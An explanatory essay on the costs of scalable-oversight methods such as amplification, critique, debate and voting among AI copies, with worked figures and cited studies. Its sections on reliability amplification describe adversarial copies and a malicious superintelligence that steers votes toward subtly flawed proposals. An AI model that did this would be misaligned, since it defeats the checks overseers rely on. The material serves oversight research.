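# Time and Compute Costs of Critique and Debate in Scalable Oversight

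## What are amplification, critique and debate, and which costs do they add?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways a supervisor can judge the work of a more capable AI system. Its best-known methods are amplification, critique and debate, which all use AI systems to help with the judging. In amplification, the AI systems answer parts of a hard question; in critique, they point out flaws in an answer; and in debate, they argue opposite sides before a judge. This help takes extra computation, and it can also take time that an AI system or a person would otherwise have spent thinking about the question itself.

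### Why a supervisor may be unable to check the work

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. People rate or compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far that holds. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on sight. For harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to find without help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the hardest tasks "beyond human scale". Its examples are economic policy and the security of a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough of either to judge what an AI system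 did there. A trainer who instead uses something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, may end up with a system that manipulates users into giving high ratings.

If an AI system writes a program of twenty thousand lines, someone has to decide whether it is safe to run. Reading it all is slow, and even a careful reader will miss things. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid experienced contractors to find bugs in code from single chatbot answers, which are far shorter than a whole program. The contractors took a median of about fifty minutes per answer and caught many fewer of the planted bugs than language models did.

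AI can also increase the amount of work that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. Ten months later, output per developer and the number of proposed changes each reviewer handled had both nearly doubled. People handed checking over to automated reviewers, and the human review that remained was increasingly approval without comment. The rate at which developers had to undo or repair accepted changes stayed flat, so the study found no sign that worse code got through.

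### The protocols

Amplification combines many calls to a weaker agent into a slower, more capable system. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, a supervisor breaks a question down by picking a useful subquestion and getting the current model's answer to it, repeats this a fixed number of times, and then puts together a final answer. For the program, the question might be whether it ever writes a user's password to its log file. The subquestions would be which functions handle passwords and whether a given one of them calls the logging code. Each is small enough to answer by inspecting the relevant code, so nobody has to read the whole program.

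The idealised limit of this process is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a massive tree of humans. The person at the top asks about the program, the copies one level down take a module each, and the copies below them take functions and single lines. Nobody can build this tree, because reaching it by training would take unlimited data and an unlimited model, but it defines precisely what amplification aims at. Whether that aim is a good one depends on whether people can break hard tasks into easier parts. Hubinger suggests that some tasks may need flashes of insight that no tree of helpers would reproduce. The 2018 experiments do not settle this, because they used artificial puzzles and split them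 with a hand-written algorithm instead of a human.

A tree of calls is too slow to run for every question, so distillation trains one fast model to imitate its output. In the 2018 experiments, the fast model learned only from questions and final answers, so it could use its own method to reach the answers. The supervisor can then use the improved model as the assistant in a new round of amplification, and repeat the process. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, gave this loop its name. If the loop works, a single call about the program eventually returns the verdict that a large team of calls would have reached. Developers still have to run the large team of calls, but they do so during training.

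A critique is a message that points out flaws in another agent's answer. McAleese and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, that takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted passage. For the program, a comment might quote one line and explain that an attacker can bypass the check it performs, so the supervisor can go straight to that line. In their study, longer critiques covered more of the real bugs but also reported more bugs that did not exist.

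In judged debate, which Irving and colleagues set out as a zero-sum game, two AI agents argue opposing sides before a judge. Both agents see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the winner. Suppose the first agent calls the program safe. The second replies that it leaks passwords in the login module. The first answers that the module strips passwords out before logging, and the second names one function where it fails to. The judge now has to read only that function. A debate follows a single path through the possible arguments, and Irving and colleagues proved that, in a mathematical idealisation, it lets a judge settle questions far beyond those the judge could check alone. With real people and real models, whether debate works depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they present as a question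 for experiment. They also note that debate can be used only in training, after which a user can take an agent's opening answer without running the debate.

In consultancy, the one-sided comparison for debate, a single agent argues for its answer before a judge, who may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are ordinarily in this judge's position when they decide whether to accept one model's answer. Experimenters often choose which side the consultant argues. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the program example, it might therefore have to defend leaky code with no opponent to point out the leak. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes consultancy easy for debate to beat, and they also compared debate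 with a judge who answers without help.

Two further methods have no judge. In group discussion, several models read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", after *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Three reviewers of the program would each list the bugs they found, swap lists, strike out false alarms, add what they had missed and vote on whether to accept the code. Independent voting, or "self-consistency", samples several answers independently and takes the majority. It is the simplest form of redundancy, which means doing the same work several times so that the other copies can outvote an error in one. It suits questions such as "safe or not?", where the answers are easy to count, better than requests for lists of bugs, which are harder to put to a vote because each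 list is worded differently.

"Debate" can mean two methods with different purposes. In judged debate, the debaters argue before a judge, usually one weaker than they are, and the debate succeeds if the judge's verdict is right. The debaters need not learn anything, and in the game that Irving and colleagues describe, an agent that switches to a new answer halfway through loses. In group discussion, the participants try to improve the group's own answer by changing their minds in response to one another. Results on one method therefore do not automatically apply to the other. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which group discussion did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses. This is evidence against expecting models to correct one another through discussion, but it leaves open whether a weaker judge who listened to the argument would have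 decided better.

### Four costs

These methods have four costs, which need separate accounts:

- The thinking budget is the time or the number of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) that an agent has left for its own reasoning after reading, criticising and replying.
- Total compute is all the computation that all the agents spend on one question.
- Elapsed time is how long the answer takes to arrive, however many agents work in parallel.
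- Judge time is the human attention, or the judge model's computation, that goes into one verdict.

Some invented figures for the program show how the four can change separately. Suppose one reviewer model uses 100,000 tokens, 40,000 to read the code and 60,000 to reason about it, and delivers its report after twenty minutes. Running three such reviewers in parallel triples total compute but barely changes elapsed time, because the supervisor waits only for the slowest. Each reviewer still has 60,000 tokens for reasoning. If each must then spend 20,000 tokens of the same allowance reading and disputing the others' reports, total compute stays the same, but each reviewer's reasoning budget falls by a third.

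Commercial tools already resemble the three reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms and post a single ranked summary. An average review takes around 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to accept the change. In the amplification experiments of 2018, training took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers, but the same elapsed time, because a second machine generated the training data in parallel.

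Judge time is the hardest of the four to predict. Three reports may agree on the one line that matters, or they may triple the reading. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of showing a person one suspected bug as

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the finding is right, $S$ the damage it would then prevent, $V$ the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ the harm of a false alarm. The middle term has no probability attached. The person pays for verification either way.

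Critique can save the final judge time while increasing the total work. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates reading-comprehension questions in Chinese. Answering a question took 17.8 minutes on average, judging a pair of other people's answers took 13.9, and judging a pair of those judgements took 10.3. Accuracy rose from 72% to 84% over these stages. These times cover only the last person's work, and Wen and colleagues estimated that reaching the final verdict took roughly five times the effort of a single answer when the earlier people's work was included. On school mathematics, accuracy also rose, but the last person saved no time.

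Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs with planted faults. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help, 56 minutes when they started from ChatGPT's comments, and 57 minutes when they started from a list that correctly named every planted fault. With so few people, the differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that help slows reviewers down, but it does count against the assumption that a correct critique must save time. The weakness of 2024 models cannot explain the lack of time savings, because one of the lists was perfect by design. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers need time to read the comments, understand them and check them against the code.

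Elapsed time is a poor measure of these costs. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that automated review cut the median time a change spent in review by 35% compared with human review. Much of that time is spent waiting in a queue, which takes nobody's attention. The automated system also handled only low-risk changes, which human reviewers might well have approved quickly too.

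Reaching each verdict with less effort does not guarantee reviewers a shorter working day. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared maintainers of open-source projects on GitHub who had adopted an AI reviewer with maintainers who had not yet adopted it. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more proposed changes, with about 14% more comments on each. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, also found slightly more trouble with review volume among those who used AI for reviewing, although this may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

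The thinking budget gets the least attention of the four, perhaps because it isn't billed as a separate item. Trębacz and colleagues varied it for a single reviewer model. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs. But as the budget shrank, its performance fell faster on model-written code, which is mostly what oversight is for, than on code written by people. The reviewer in that test did not have to debate other reviewers. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2016 that agents who must dispute and criticise one another's choices have less time to think about their own, and he left open whether anything could offset the loss. Extra compute is the natural candidate, but it can go to more reviewers, who produce more reports to read, or to a longer allowance for each reviewer, which usually means a longer wait.

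## Why does critique leave each agent less time to think?

Christiano's remark about lost thinking time comes from an October 2016 proposal for making AI systems fail less often. In amplification, every extra call to an agent is another chance for something to go wrong, so he suggested that several copies of the agent discuss each decision and then vote on it. The discussion has to fit into the time each copy already had for the decision, so each copy has less time to think.

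### How combining agents multiplies failures

A textbook chapter, *Iterated Amplification*, gives a simple case. An agent misbehaves in 1% of its decisions, a larger process combines ten of those decisions, and a single bad one ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the process fails with probability

$$1-(1-0.01)^{10}\approx 9.6\%$$

which is nearly ten times the original rate. Suppose the ten-decision process then becomes the building block of a second round. That round rests on a hundred of the original decisions and fails 63% of the time. A third round rests on a thousand and almost always fails. Starting with a far more reliable agent only postpones the collapse, because each round multiplies the error again.

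Real processes may be less fragile, since a supervisor who asks ten subquestions might notice that one answer contradicts the others. Christiano accepted that amplification with no loss of reliability would remove the problem, but he thought it would be harder to design than a separate step that restores reliability afterwards.

The training method also affects how much the problem matters. If the fast model learns by imitating the amplified system, reliability falls with each round unless something restores it. If it learns instead from an overseer's ratings, an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little to make a seriously harmful action worthwhile. Christiano thought that even then, imperfect training might leave some chance of a bad decision, which later rounds of amplification would increase.

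### A vote among three copies

Reliability amplification combines copies of an agent that usually works into a system that is about as capable but fails much less often. Christiano modelled the failures pessimistically, assuming that a copy is an adversary with probability $\varepsilon$ and is otherwise aligned, meaning that it does what its supervisor would want on every input.

For a single decision, the scheme draws three copies. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for as many of the three proposals as it approves of, and the scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the possible draws are:

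| Adversaries among the three copies | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | A good action |
| One | 2.94% | Depends on whether the aligned copies reject the bad proposal |
| Two or three | 0.03% | Probably a bad action |

The scheme can do little against two adversaries, but a single adversary is about a hundred times more likely, so nearly all the possible improvement comes from handling that case. With one adversary, picking one of the three proposals at random would select the adversary's a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be 1%.

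Voting helps only if the aligned copies can tell good proposals from bad. If they approve each other's proposals and reject the adversary's, the good proposals get at least two approvals each and the bad one gets only the adversary's. If one aligned copy also approves the bad proposal, the adversary can force a three-way tie by voting only for itself, and if both approve it, the adversary can win the same way.

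Let $q$ be the probability that the bad proposal wins when exactly one copy is an adversary, and assume that two adversaries always win. The failure rate of the whole scheme is then

$$3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2q+3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3$$

When the aligned copies never let the bad proposal win, $q$ is zero and the error rate is roughly $3\varepsilon^2$, so an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%. Christiano described this as a reduction from $\varepsilon$ to $O(\varepsilon^2)$, meaning at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon^2$, and regarded it as essentially the best case. If the aligned copies sometimes fail to stop the bad proposal, the first term dominates and the error falls only by a constant factor. To cut an error rate of 1% tenfold, they must stop the bad proposal nearly 98 times in 100.

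Christiano expected this kind of constant-factor improvement to be more likely, because aligned agents will not always agree or spot a bad proposal. Even a small advantage over chance would be useful, since copies of the improved system could each act as a single agent in another vote. But each repetition needs more copies and more discussion.

### Why the copies have to talk

Simple redundancy needs no discussion between copies of a model when every correct run gives the same output. In an example from *Iterated Amplification*, three copies of a language model independently diagnose the same patient. Copies agree if they name the same disease, so a program can count their votes.

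Many tasks have no single correct answer. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. Three copies would give three different answers about 97% of the time, so there would usually be no majority. If the copies with good answers can't agree with each other, there is no way to single out the bad answer, and the failure rate can't fall below 1%. The copies must therefore be able to read an unfamiliar proposal, recognize that it is acceptable, and settle on one acceptable answer.

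A series of decisions requires more agreement than a single decision. Suppose three copies are managing a long project, and each proposes a sensible first step from a different plan. Choosing one step commits the group to the plan of the copy that proposed it. If that copy later turns out to be the bad one, the other two cannot carry on, because they don't know its plan in enough detail. Christiano concluded that the copies would have to develop a shared version of the plan that one of them would have followed privately, so that the others could continue without that copy. He also suggested a weaker version, in which two copies share a plan and the third settles any later dispute between them. In both versions, copies have to explain and learn plans as well as judge single actions.

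### What the discussion takes from each hour

Running a calculation three times instead of once triples the computation but leaves each run unchanged. In reliability amplification, arguing and criticising also take up each agent's own time. Christiano was unsure whether anything could offset this loss of time.

Critique leaves each agent less time to think because the setting fixes how long an agent runs. In *Capability amplification*, which Christiano published earlier the same month, the builder of the amplified system may use any number of copies of the agent and any other tools, but must finish within a time limit. Christiano chose one day for the whole process and one second for a run of the agent. For experiments with people, he suggested starting from a person who thinks for an hour. The time each copy has is part of the definition of the agent, so a person who thinks for two hours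 is a different agent, and nobody has yet shown that this agent is as reliable as the first.

Suppose each of three agents has 60 minutes. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* measured adults reading short texts silently at 252 words a minute and talking about familiar topics at 175. If a proposal runs to 1,500 words and a critique to 350, and the agents dictate their critiques and replies, one agent's hour might go like this:

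| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading the other two proposals | 12 |
| Working out and dictating a critique of each | 10 |
| Reading two critiques of its own proposal | 3 |
| Replying to both | 5 |
| Voting | 2 |
| **Left for its own reasoning** | **28** |

The lengths and the time for working out replies are invented, but the reading and speaking speeds are measured. At those speeds, reading and speaking alone take about 21 minutes, even if the agent never stops to consider what it has read. In the remaining 28 minutes, the agent also has to write up its own proposal clearly enough for the others to judge, which an agent working alone could skip.

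The three agents still use 180 agent-minutes in total, and the answer still takes an hour because they work in parallel. Together they spend 84 minutes on their own reasoning, more than the 60 that one agent would have had alone, but each gets only 28. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. Three short attempts may be enough to find a bug that any careful reader would spot, but all three agents may fail at a proof that takes 40 minutes to work out.

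Adding agents makes the shortage worse. In this example, every agent needs 15 more minutes for each agent added, with six to read the new agent's proposal, five to criticise it and four to deal with the new agent's critique. With four agents, each has 13 minutes left. With five, the discussion alone would take each agent 62 minutes, which is more than the hour available. If the agents voted independently and never read one another's work, each would keep the full hour even if there were a hundred of them.

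The count somewhat overstates the loss of thinking time. An agent can spot a mistake in its own proposal by reading a rival's, and in Christiano's scheme the agents talk before they propose, so they can still use what they learn. Part of the 32 minutes then goes to thinking about the decision. This benefit disappears when the critiques arrive after the proposals are final, as in the table. Language models read far faster than people, but their reading and reasoning can still share a limited token budget.

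Extra thinking time should make an agent more capable. In an example from Christiano's *Capability amplification*, a second copy of the agent looks at a problem first and passes on a hint. Christiano hoped the pair would be smarter than one copy because it has twice as long to think. By the same reasoning, halving an agent's thinking time should make it less capable, though how much less will vary by task.

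One obvious fix, stopping the clock while the agents argue, can undermine the time limit. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* considers a similar problem with workers who have 15 minutes each and can pass subquestions to other workers. If the clock keeps running while a worker waits for answers, every subquestion has to fit into that worker's 15 minutes. Stopping it gives the worker extra time to think, which breaks one of the project's main constraints. Ought prefers to hand the task to a new worker after each subquestion. The new worker has a full 15 minutes but lacks any thoughts the first worker didn't write down. Notes can preserve some of these, but they take time to write and read. Handing the critiques to fresh copies of the agents would create the same difficulty, because each copy would have to learn about the problem before judging a proposal.

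Christiano also described tasks on which no number of copies can make up for a lack of time. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function of a string of ones and zeros. The person can receive one digit per second, and the only way to find the function's value is to give the person the whole string. In a procedure that lasts 3,600 seconds, each copy can receive at most 3,600 digits, so even a million copies can't find the value for a longer string. If critique takes 1,900 of those seconds, the limit falls to 1,700 digits.

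Few real tasks are this impossible to divide. Christiano gave a more realistic example, in which people who have never learned calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, with one day each. Perhaps no one could learn the subject in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people. Christiano called this a hard problem but did not show that it was impossible.

### When the gain in reliability is worth the loss

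Each reliability step costs some capability, and each capability step costs some reliability. The scheme works only if alternating them improves both. Let one capability step add $\Delta'$ units of capability and multiply the error rate by $R'$. Let one reliability step subtract $\Delta$ units and divide the error rate by $R$. After $a$ capability steps and $b$ reliability steps, both have improved if

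$$a\Delta'-b\Delta>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad a\log R'-b\log R<0$$

Some mix of steps meets both requirements exactly when

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'}>\frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

This is Christiano's balance condition. The left side is the capability amplification gains per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability the vote loses per unit of reliability restored. The condition uses logarithms because error rates multiply from step to step, while capability is additive. $\Delta$ includes lost thinking time.

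Suppose a capability step adds 1 unit of capability and triples the error, while a reliability step removes 1 unit and cuts the error tenfold. Two capability steps and one reliability step then add 1 unit overall and multiply the error by 0.9 (3 × 3 ÷ 10), so repeating the cycle improves both capability and reliability.

Now suppose the discussion takes more of each agent's time, so that a reliability step loses 2.5 units. The same three steps then leave the system half a unit weaker than it began. A third capability step would leave it half a unit stronger, but with 2.7 times its starting error. No other mix of steps works either, because with these numbers a mix can work only if a reliability step loses no more than about 2.1 units.

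Just below that limit, the scheme works but is very slow. If each reliability step loses 2 units, 25 capability steps and 12 reliability steps gain 1 unit overall and leave the error at about 0.85 times its original level. The same gain took only three steps, instead of 37, when each reliability step lost 1 unit. A moderate increase in the time spent on critique could therefore make the method impractical well before the method became impossible.

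The result changes if aligned copies always recognise a bad proposal. The vote then turns an error of $\varepsilon$ into about $3\varepsilon^2$, and the benefit grows as the error shrinks. If the reliability step that lowers capability by 2.5 units is followed by three capability steps, capability rises by half a unit overall. The error becomes about $81\varepsilon^2$, which is lower than $\varepsilon$ whenever the starting error is below about 1.2%. Christiano argued more generally that, under this assumption, a reliable enough agent can make up for any fixed loss of capability. However, he doubted that recognition would be this good, and noted that errors by the human and by the training procedure limit how low the error rate can go.

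All these calculations greatly simplify capability by treating it as a single quantity that changes by the same amount at every step. Christiano considered the balance condition quite plausible but not certain. He also required the capability step to be efficient enough to supply the feedback for training, so a scheme could meet the balance condition and still need too much compute to be usable. Each step needs even more compute if agents vote at every point in a tree of delegated questions.

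### When a vote among copies fails

Christiano's scheme also requires the three agents to have roughly equal abilities. A malicious superintelligence grouped with two ordinary people is likely to dominate the discussion even when it is wrong. Even if its own proposal loses the vote, it can decide which of the other two goes ahead by approving only one, and it can choose the one with a flaw too subtle for the others to foresee. Drawing three agents instead of one makes it almost three times as likely that at least one is an adversary, so a powerful adversary could make the group less safe than a single agent.

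When the agents are equally capable, the aligned ones can counter this influence by favouring the better of the two good proposals, if they have time to compare them. But they must divide their hour between solving the problem and checking proposals, while an adversary that does not care about solving it can spend the whole hour making a bad proposal persuasive.

A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it assumes a small chance of failure on every input. Nearly every copy might fail on some questions, and voting would then make failure more likely. If each copy independently fails on a certain question 90% of the time, at least two of three copies will fail on it about 97% of the time. Another reader remarked that combining three identical agents is not useful, because the method depends on the agents making different mistakes.

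Christiano replied that an aligned agent, by his definition, must behave well on every input. He treated rare inputs that cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make such inputs much harder to find. The mathematics of the vote is consistent under his definition, but a developer still has to find out whether a real model meets it. A model with an average error rate of 1% might fail at random once in a hundred attempts at any question. Three copies could then reduce the rate to 0.03%, if they recognised every bad proposal. Or the model might always fail on one question in a hundred, and then the rate would stay at 1% however long the copies argued. A developer could tell the two cases apart by putting each question to the model many times.

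## What does redundancy cost when agents delegate to other agents?

Christiano's vote protects a single decision, but a tree of delegated questions contains many, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the final answer. Each agent in the tree therefore needs its own vote among copies. With seven copies of each agent, this can multiply total compute by seven if the copies share the answers they get from the agents they delegate to, or by more than two thousand if they don't.

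### A tree of 1,111 agents

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether a large program ever leaks a password. An agent at the root splits the question among 10 helpers, one for each module. Each helper asks 10 more agents about single files, and each of those asks 10 more about single functions. The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents. Assume that each gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that one wrong answer anywhere makes the verdict wrong. The chance that every agent is right is

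$$0.99^{1111}\approx 0.000014$$

or about 1 in 70,000. Repeating the whole tree and voting only on the final verdict would not help, because nearly every run would contain an error.

Now let $n$ copies answer each of the 1,111 questions, with $n$ odd, and let a program take the majority each time. A vote goes wrong only if more than half of the copies are wrong, which has probability

$$P_n=\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-j}$$

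where $\varepsilon$ is the 1% error rate. The chance of at least one wrong vote in the tree is $1-(1-P_n)^{1111}$.

| Copies of each agent | Chance that a given vote is wrong | Chance of any wrong vote in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 99.999% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 28% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.04% |

The calculation overstates the risk of failure by treating every error as fatal, since a wrong answer about one harmless function might change nothing. It also assumes that errors are independent, which understates the risk because copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

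### Why a larger tree needs few extra copies

Each extra pair of copies makes a wrong vote about thirty times less likely, so a few pairs can offset a very large increase in the number of votes. To see this in general, note that $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1-\varepsilon$, so any particular pattern in which most of the copies are wrong has a probability of at most $(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))^{n/2}$. There are $2^{n-1}$ such patterns. Therefore

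$$P_n\le\tfrac12\,\bigl(4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)^{n/2}$$

With $N$ agents in the tree, the chance of any wrong vote is at most $NP_n$. To keep it below a target $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2\ln(N/2\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))\bigr)}$$

The number of copies each agent needs grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. If the tree grows by three levels, to 1,111,111 agents, 11 copies of each keep the chance of a wrong vote at about 0.05%. That is only four more copies per agent for a tree a thousand times larger. Total compute still rises about 1,600-fold, nearly all of it because there are more questions to answer.

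The number of copies needed depends much more on the agents' error rate than on the size of the tree. For the original tree and a target of 0.04%, the formula gives 9 copies when agents are wrong 1% of the time (slightly more than the 7 that suffice) and nearly 700 when they are wrong 40% of the time.

### Silent votes and discussions

A program can count the copies' yes-or-no answers to the password questions, so the copies never read one another's work and each keeps its whole thinking budget. Judge time stays the same because the supervisor still reads one verdict. Elapsed time barely rises when the copies run in parallel, so almost all of the added overhead is in total compute.

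Discussion would also take up the agents' time. In the earlier example, it took 32 minutes of each hour. At that rate, three copies of each of the 1,111 agents would spend about 1,780 of their 3,333 agent-hours on discussion. With seven copies of each agent, discussion would take longer than the hour available.

### Sharing answers or rerunning the work below

The seven copies of the root agent all need answers from the 10 helpers. The cheap method is to take one vote on each helper's answer and give the winning answer to all seven copies. Every question in the tree then takes seven calls, for a total of

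$$7\times1{,}111=7{,}777$$

Alternatively, each copy can commission its own helpers and rerun everything beneath it. The seven root copies then put 70 questions to the level below, each answered by seven copies, and the multiplication continues down the tree:

$$7+7^2\cdot10+7^3\cdot100+7^4\cdot1{,}000=2{,}435{,}797$$

Rerunning takes 313 times as many calls as sharing. Adding another level would multiply the number of calls by about 70 with rerunning and about 10 with sharing.

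Rerunning the work does make the verdict more reliable. When copies share answers, one wrong vote misleads all seven copies above it, but when they rerun the work, a wrong answer reaches only one of the seven, and the others can outvote it. This lowers the chance of a wrong verdict from about 1 in 2,600 to about 1 in 2.9 million. But sharing answers among 11 copies is nearly as reliable, at about 1 in 2 million, and takes 12,221 calls, a two-hundredth as many as rerunning.

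Copies can share answers only if they generate the same subquestions, which won't happen if the seven root copies divide the program in seven different ways. They can first vote on how to divide it, which adds seven calls for each of the 111 agents that delegate and brings the total to 8,554. That total is still low, but voting runs into the difficulty Christiano raised about long projects, because copies with different sensible plans have to settle on one.

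### How distillation keeps the cost from compounding

Distillation avoids rerunning the tree by training a model on the answers one level at a time. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues decomposed questions by only one step in each iteration. Each helper's answer came from a single call to the current model, with no further delegation.

For the password question, the first round would combine answers about functions to train a model that can judge a file in one call. The second round would use that model to train one that judges modules, and the third would train one that judges the whole program. Without voting, each training question takes 11 calls, one for the delegating agent and 10 for its helpers. Running seven copies of each agent raises this to 77 if the delegating copies share the helpers' answers. If each delegating copy reran its helpers, the total would still be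 only 497, because the model from the previous round replaces the deeper levels and only two levels ever run.

With 10,000 training questions in each of the three rounds, the shared method takes 2.31 million calls, slightly fewer than the fully rerun tree needs for one answer. Afterwards, every new question takes a single call. The 10,000 is invented and probably far too low. On the 2018 puzzles, ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, and amplification needed somewhat more training steps. Distillation therefore saves compute only when the model will answer a great many questions.

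Those experiments needed only tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question, because a second model learned to imitate the splitting and produced the rest of the training data. If seven people independently demonstrated each split, the human work would rise sevenfold, but the tree's depth would not multiply it further.

Christiano and colleagues compared their method to dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the result in a table. Their method uses a neural network instead of a table. They also had the model process the background material for a group of questions once and reuse that work for every subquestion, which made training about ten times faster.

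Their procedure used no votes, and the algorithm that split the questions made no mistakes. The experiments therefore support the claim that a trained model can replace a tree of calls, but they did not test whether it would be as reliable as a tree with a vote at every agent. Training can also introduce errors. A vote in the next round can remove errors that vary between calls, but not errors the model has learned to repeat.

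### Collman and Wentworth on spending 99% of the effort on checks

Two alignment researchers, Joe Collman and John Wentworth, disagreed about how much redundancy could help HCH, the idealised tree of people. Drawing on experience of growing organisations, Wentworth argued that good ways to divide a problem are scarce and that people struggle to judge specialist work without knowing the field. He expected HCH to fail for the same reasons large bureaucracies do.

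Collman replied that, if the person in the tree is capable and cautious, this mostly shows that HCH would be inefficient, and it was never meant to be efficient. HCH could spend more than 99% of its time on robustness. It might look more like science than a bureaucracy, with many teams trying different approaches, criticising one another and failing more often than they succeed.

Nobody could run such a tree directly. If 99% of each agent's delegated questions were checks, an agent with 10 useful questions would ask 1,000. Three levels of this would take about a billion calls, roughly 900,000 times as many as the plain tree. Collman accepted that a system people actually train might have to give up some robustness for efficiency, or the reverse, and that the extra caution could make it uncompetitive. But he pointed out that distillation could limit the overhead to a constant multiple of human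 training time. In the example, a training question would take 1,001 calls instead of 11, or 91 times as many, however deep the tree. He added that distillation has its own problems.

Wentworth answered that the difficulty concerns capability as well as efficiency. Someone who lacks the context to tell "real expertise from prestigious fakery" probably also can't tell who does have that context, so delegating the choice of expert raises the same problem again. If the person at the top fails to convey what they want, nobody below can correct the mistake. And the people in a tree must choose to spend 99% of their time on robustness and know which checks would be useful.

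Collman would send a complex question unaltered to many teams instead of having the top person divide it. Agents lower down could check the original wording and ask about anything ambiguous. He also imagined replacing one person with a hand-picked team. But he conceded that his case was weaker for trained systems, where such elaborate structures are impractical. Wentworth was unpersuaded because he thought an observer watching a system work could not tell which questions it had failed to ask without already knowing them. He acknowledged that people have the same problem with their own reasoning.

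In the password example, if every agent knows what a leak looks like and overlooks one in a hundred, more copies will catch nearly all the leaks, and Collman is right that the remaining issue is cost. But if no agent knows that the program's crash reports can carry passwords to an outside company, all seven copies of every agent will miss this leak, and the votes will be unanimous. The 1% error rate assumes that the agents have the knowledge Wentworth worries they lack.

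Collman's teams would do more than vote. One of them might find the crash reports and explain them to the others, so this kind of redundancy can supply missing context. Wentworth gave reasons to doubt that it would do so reliably, but his evidence came from human organisations. Wei Dai objected that, according to economic theory, most inefficiencies in organisations arise because members have different interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. He also feared that a huge tree of agents would favour persuasive errors, because agents pass convincing messages upwards whether or not they are true. Majority voting would not remove these errors, since they are the ones most likely to win votes.

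### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested redundancy on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counted as failure. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, chose each move and wrote out the resulting position for the next call. The calls form a chain instead of a tree, but here too every part has to be right.

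In place of a fixed number of copies, Meyerson and colleagues kept sampling answers to each step until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer comes up with probability $p$ and has a single wrong rival, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For all $s$ steps to succeed with probability at least $t$, the required lead is

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)}\right\rceil$$

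Here $k$ grows with the logarithm of $s$, as the number of copies did in the tree. A step takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to $s\ln s$. Elapsed time grows only in proportion to $s$, because the votes on each step can run in parallel.

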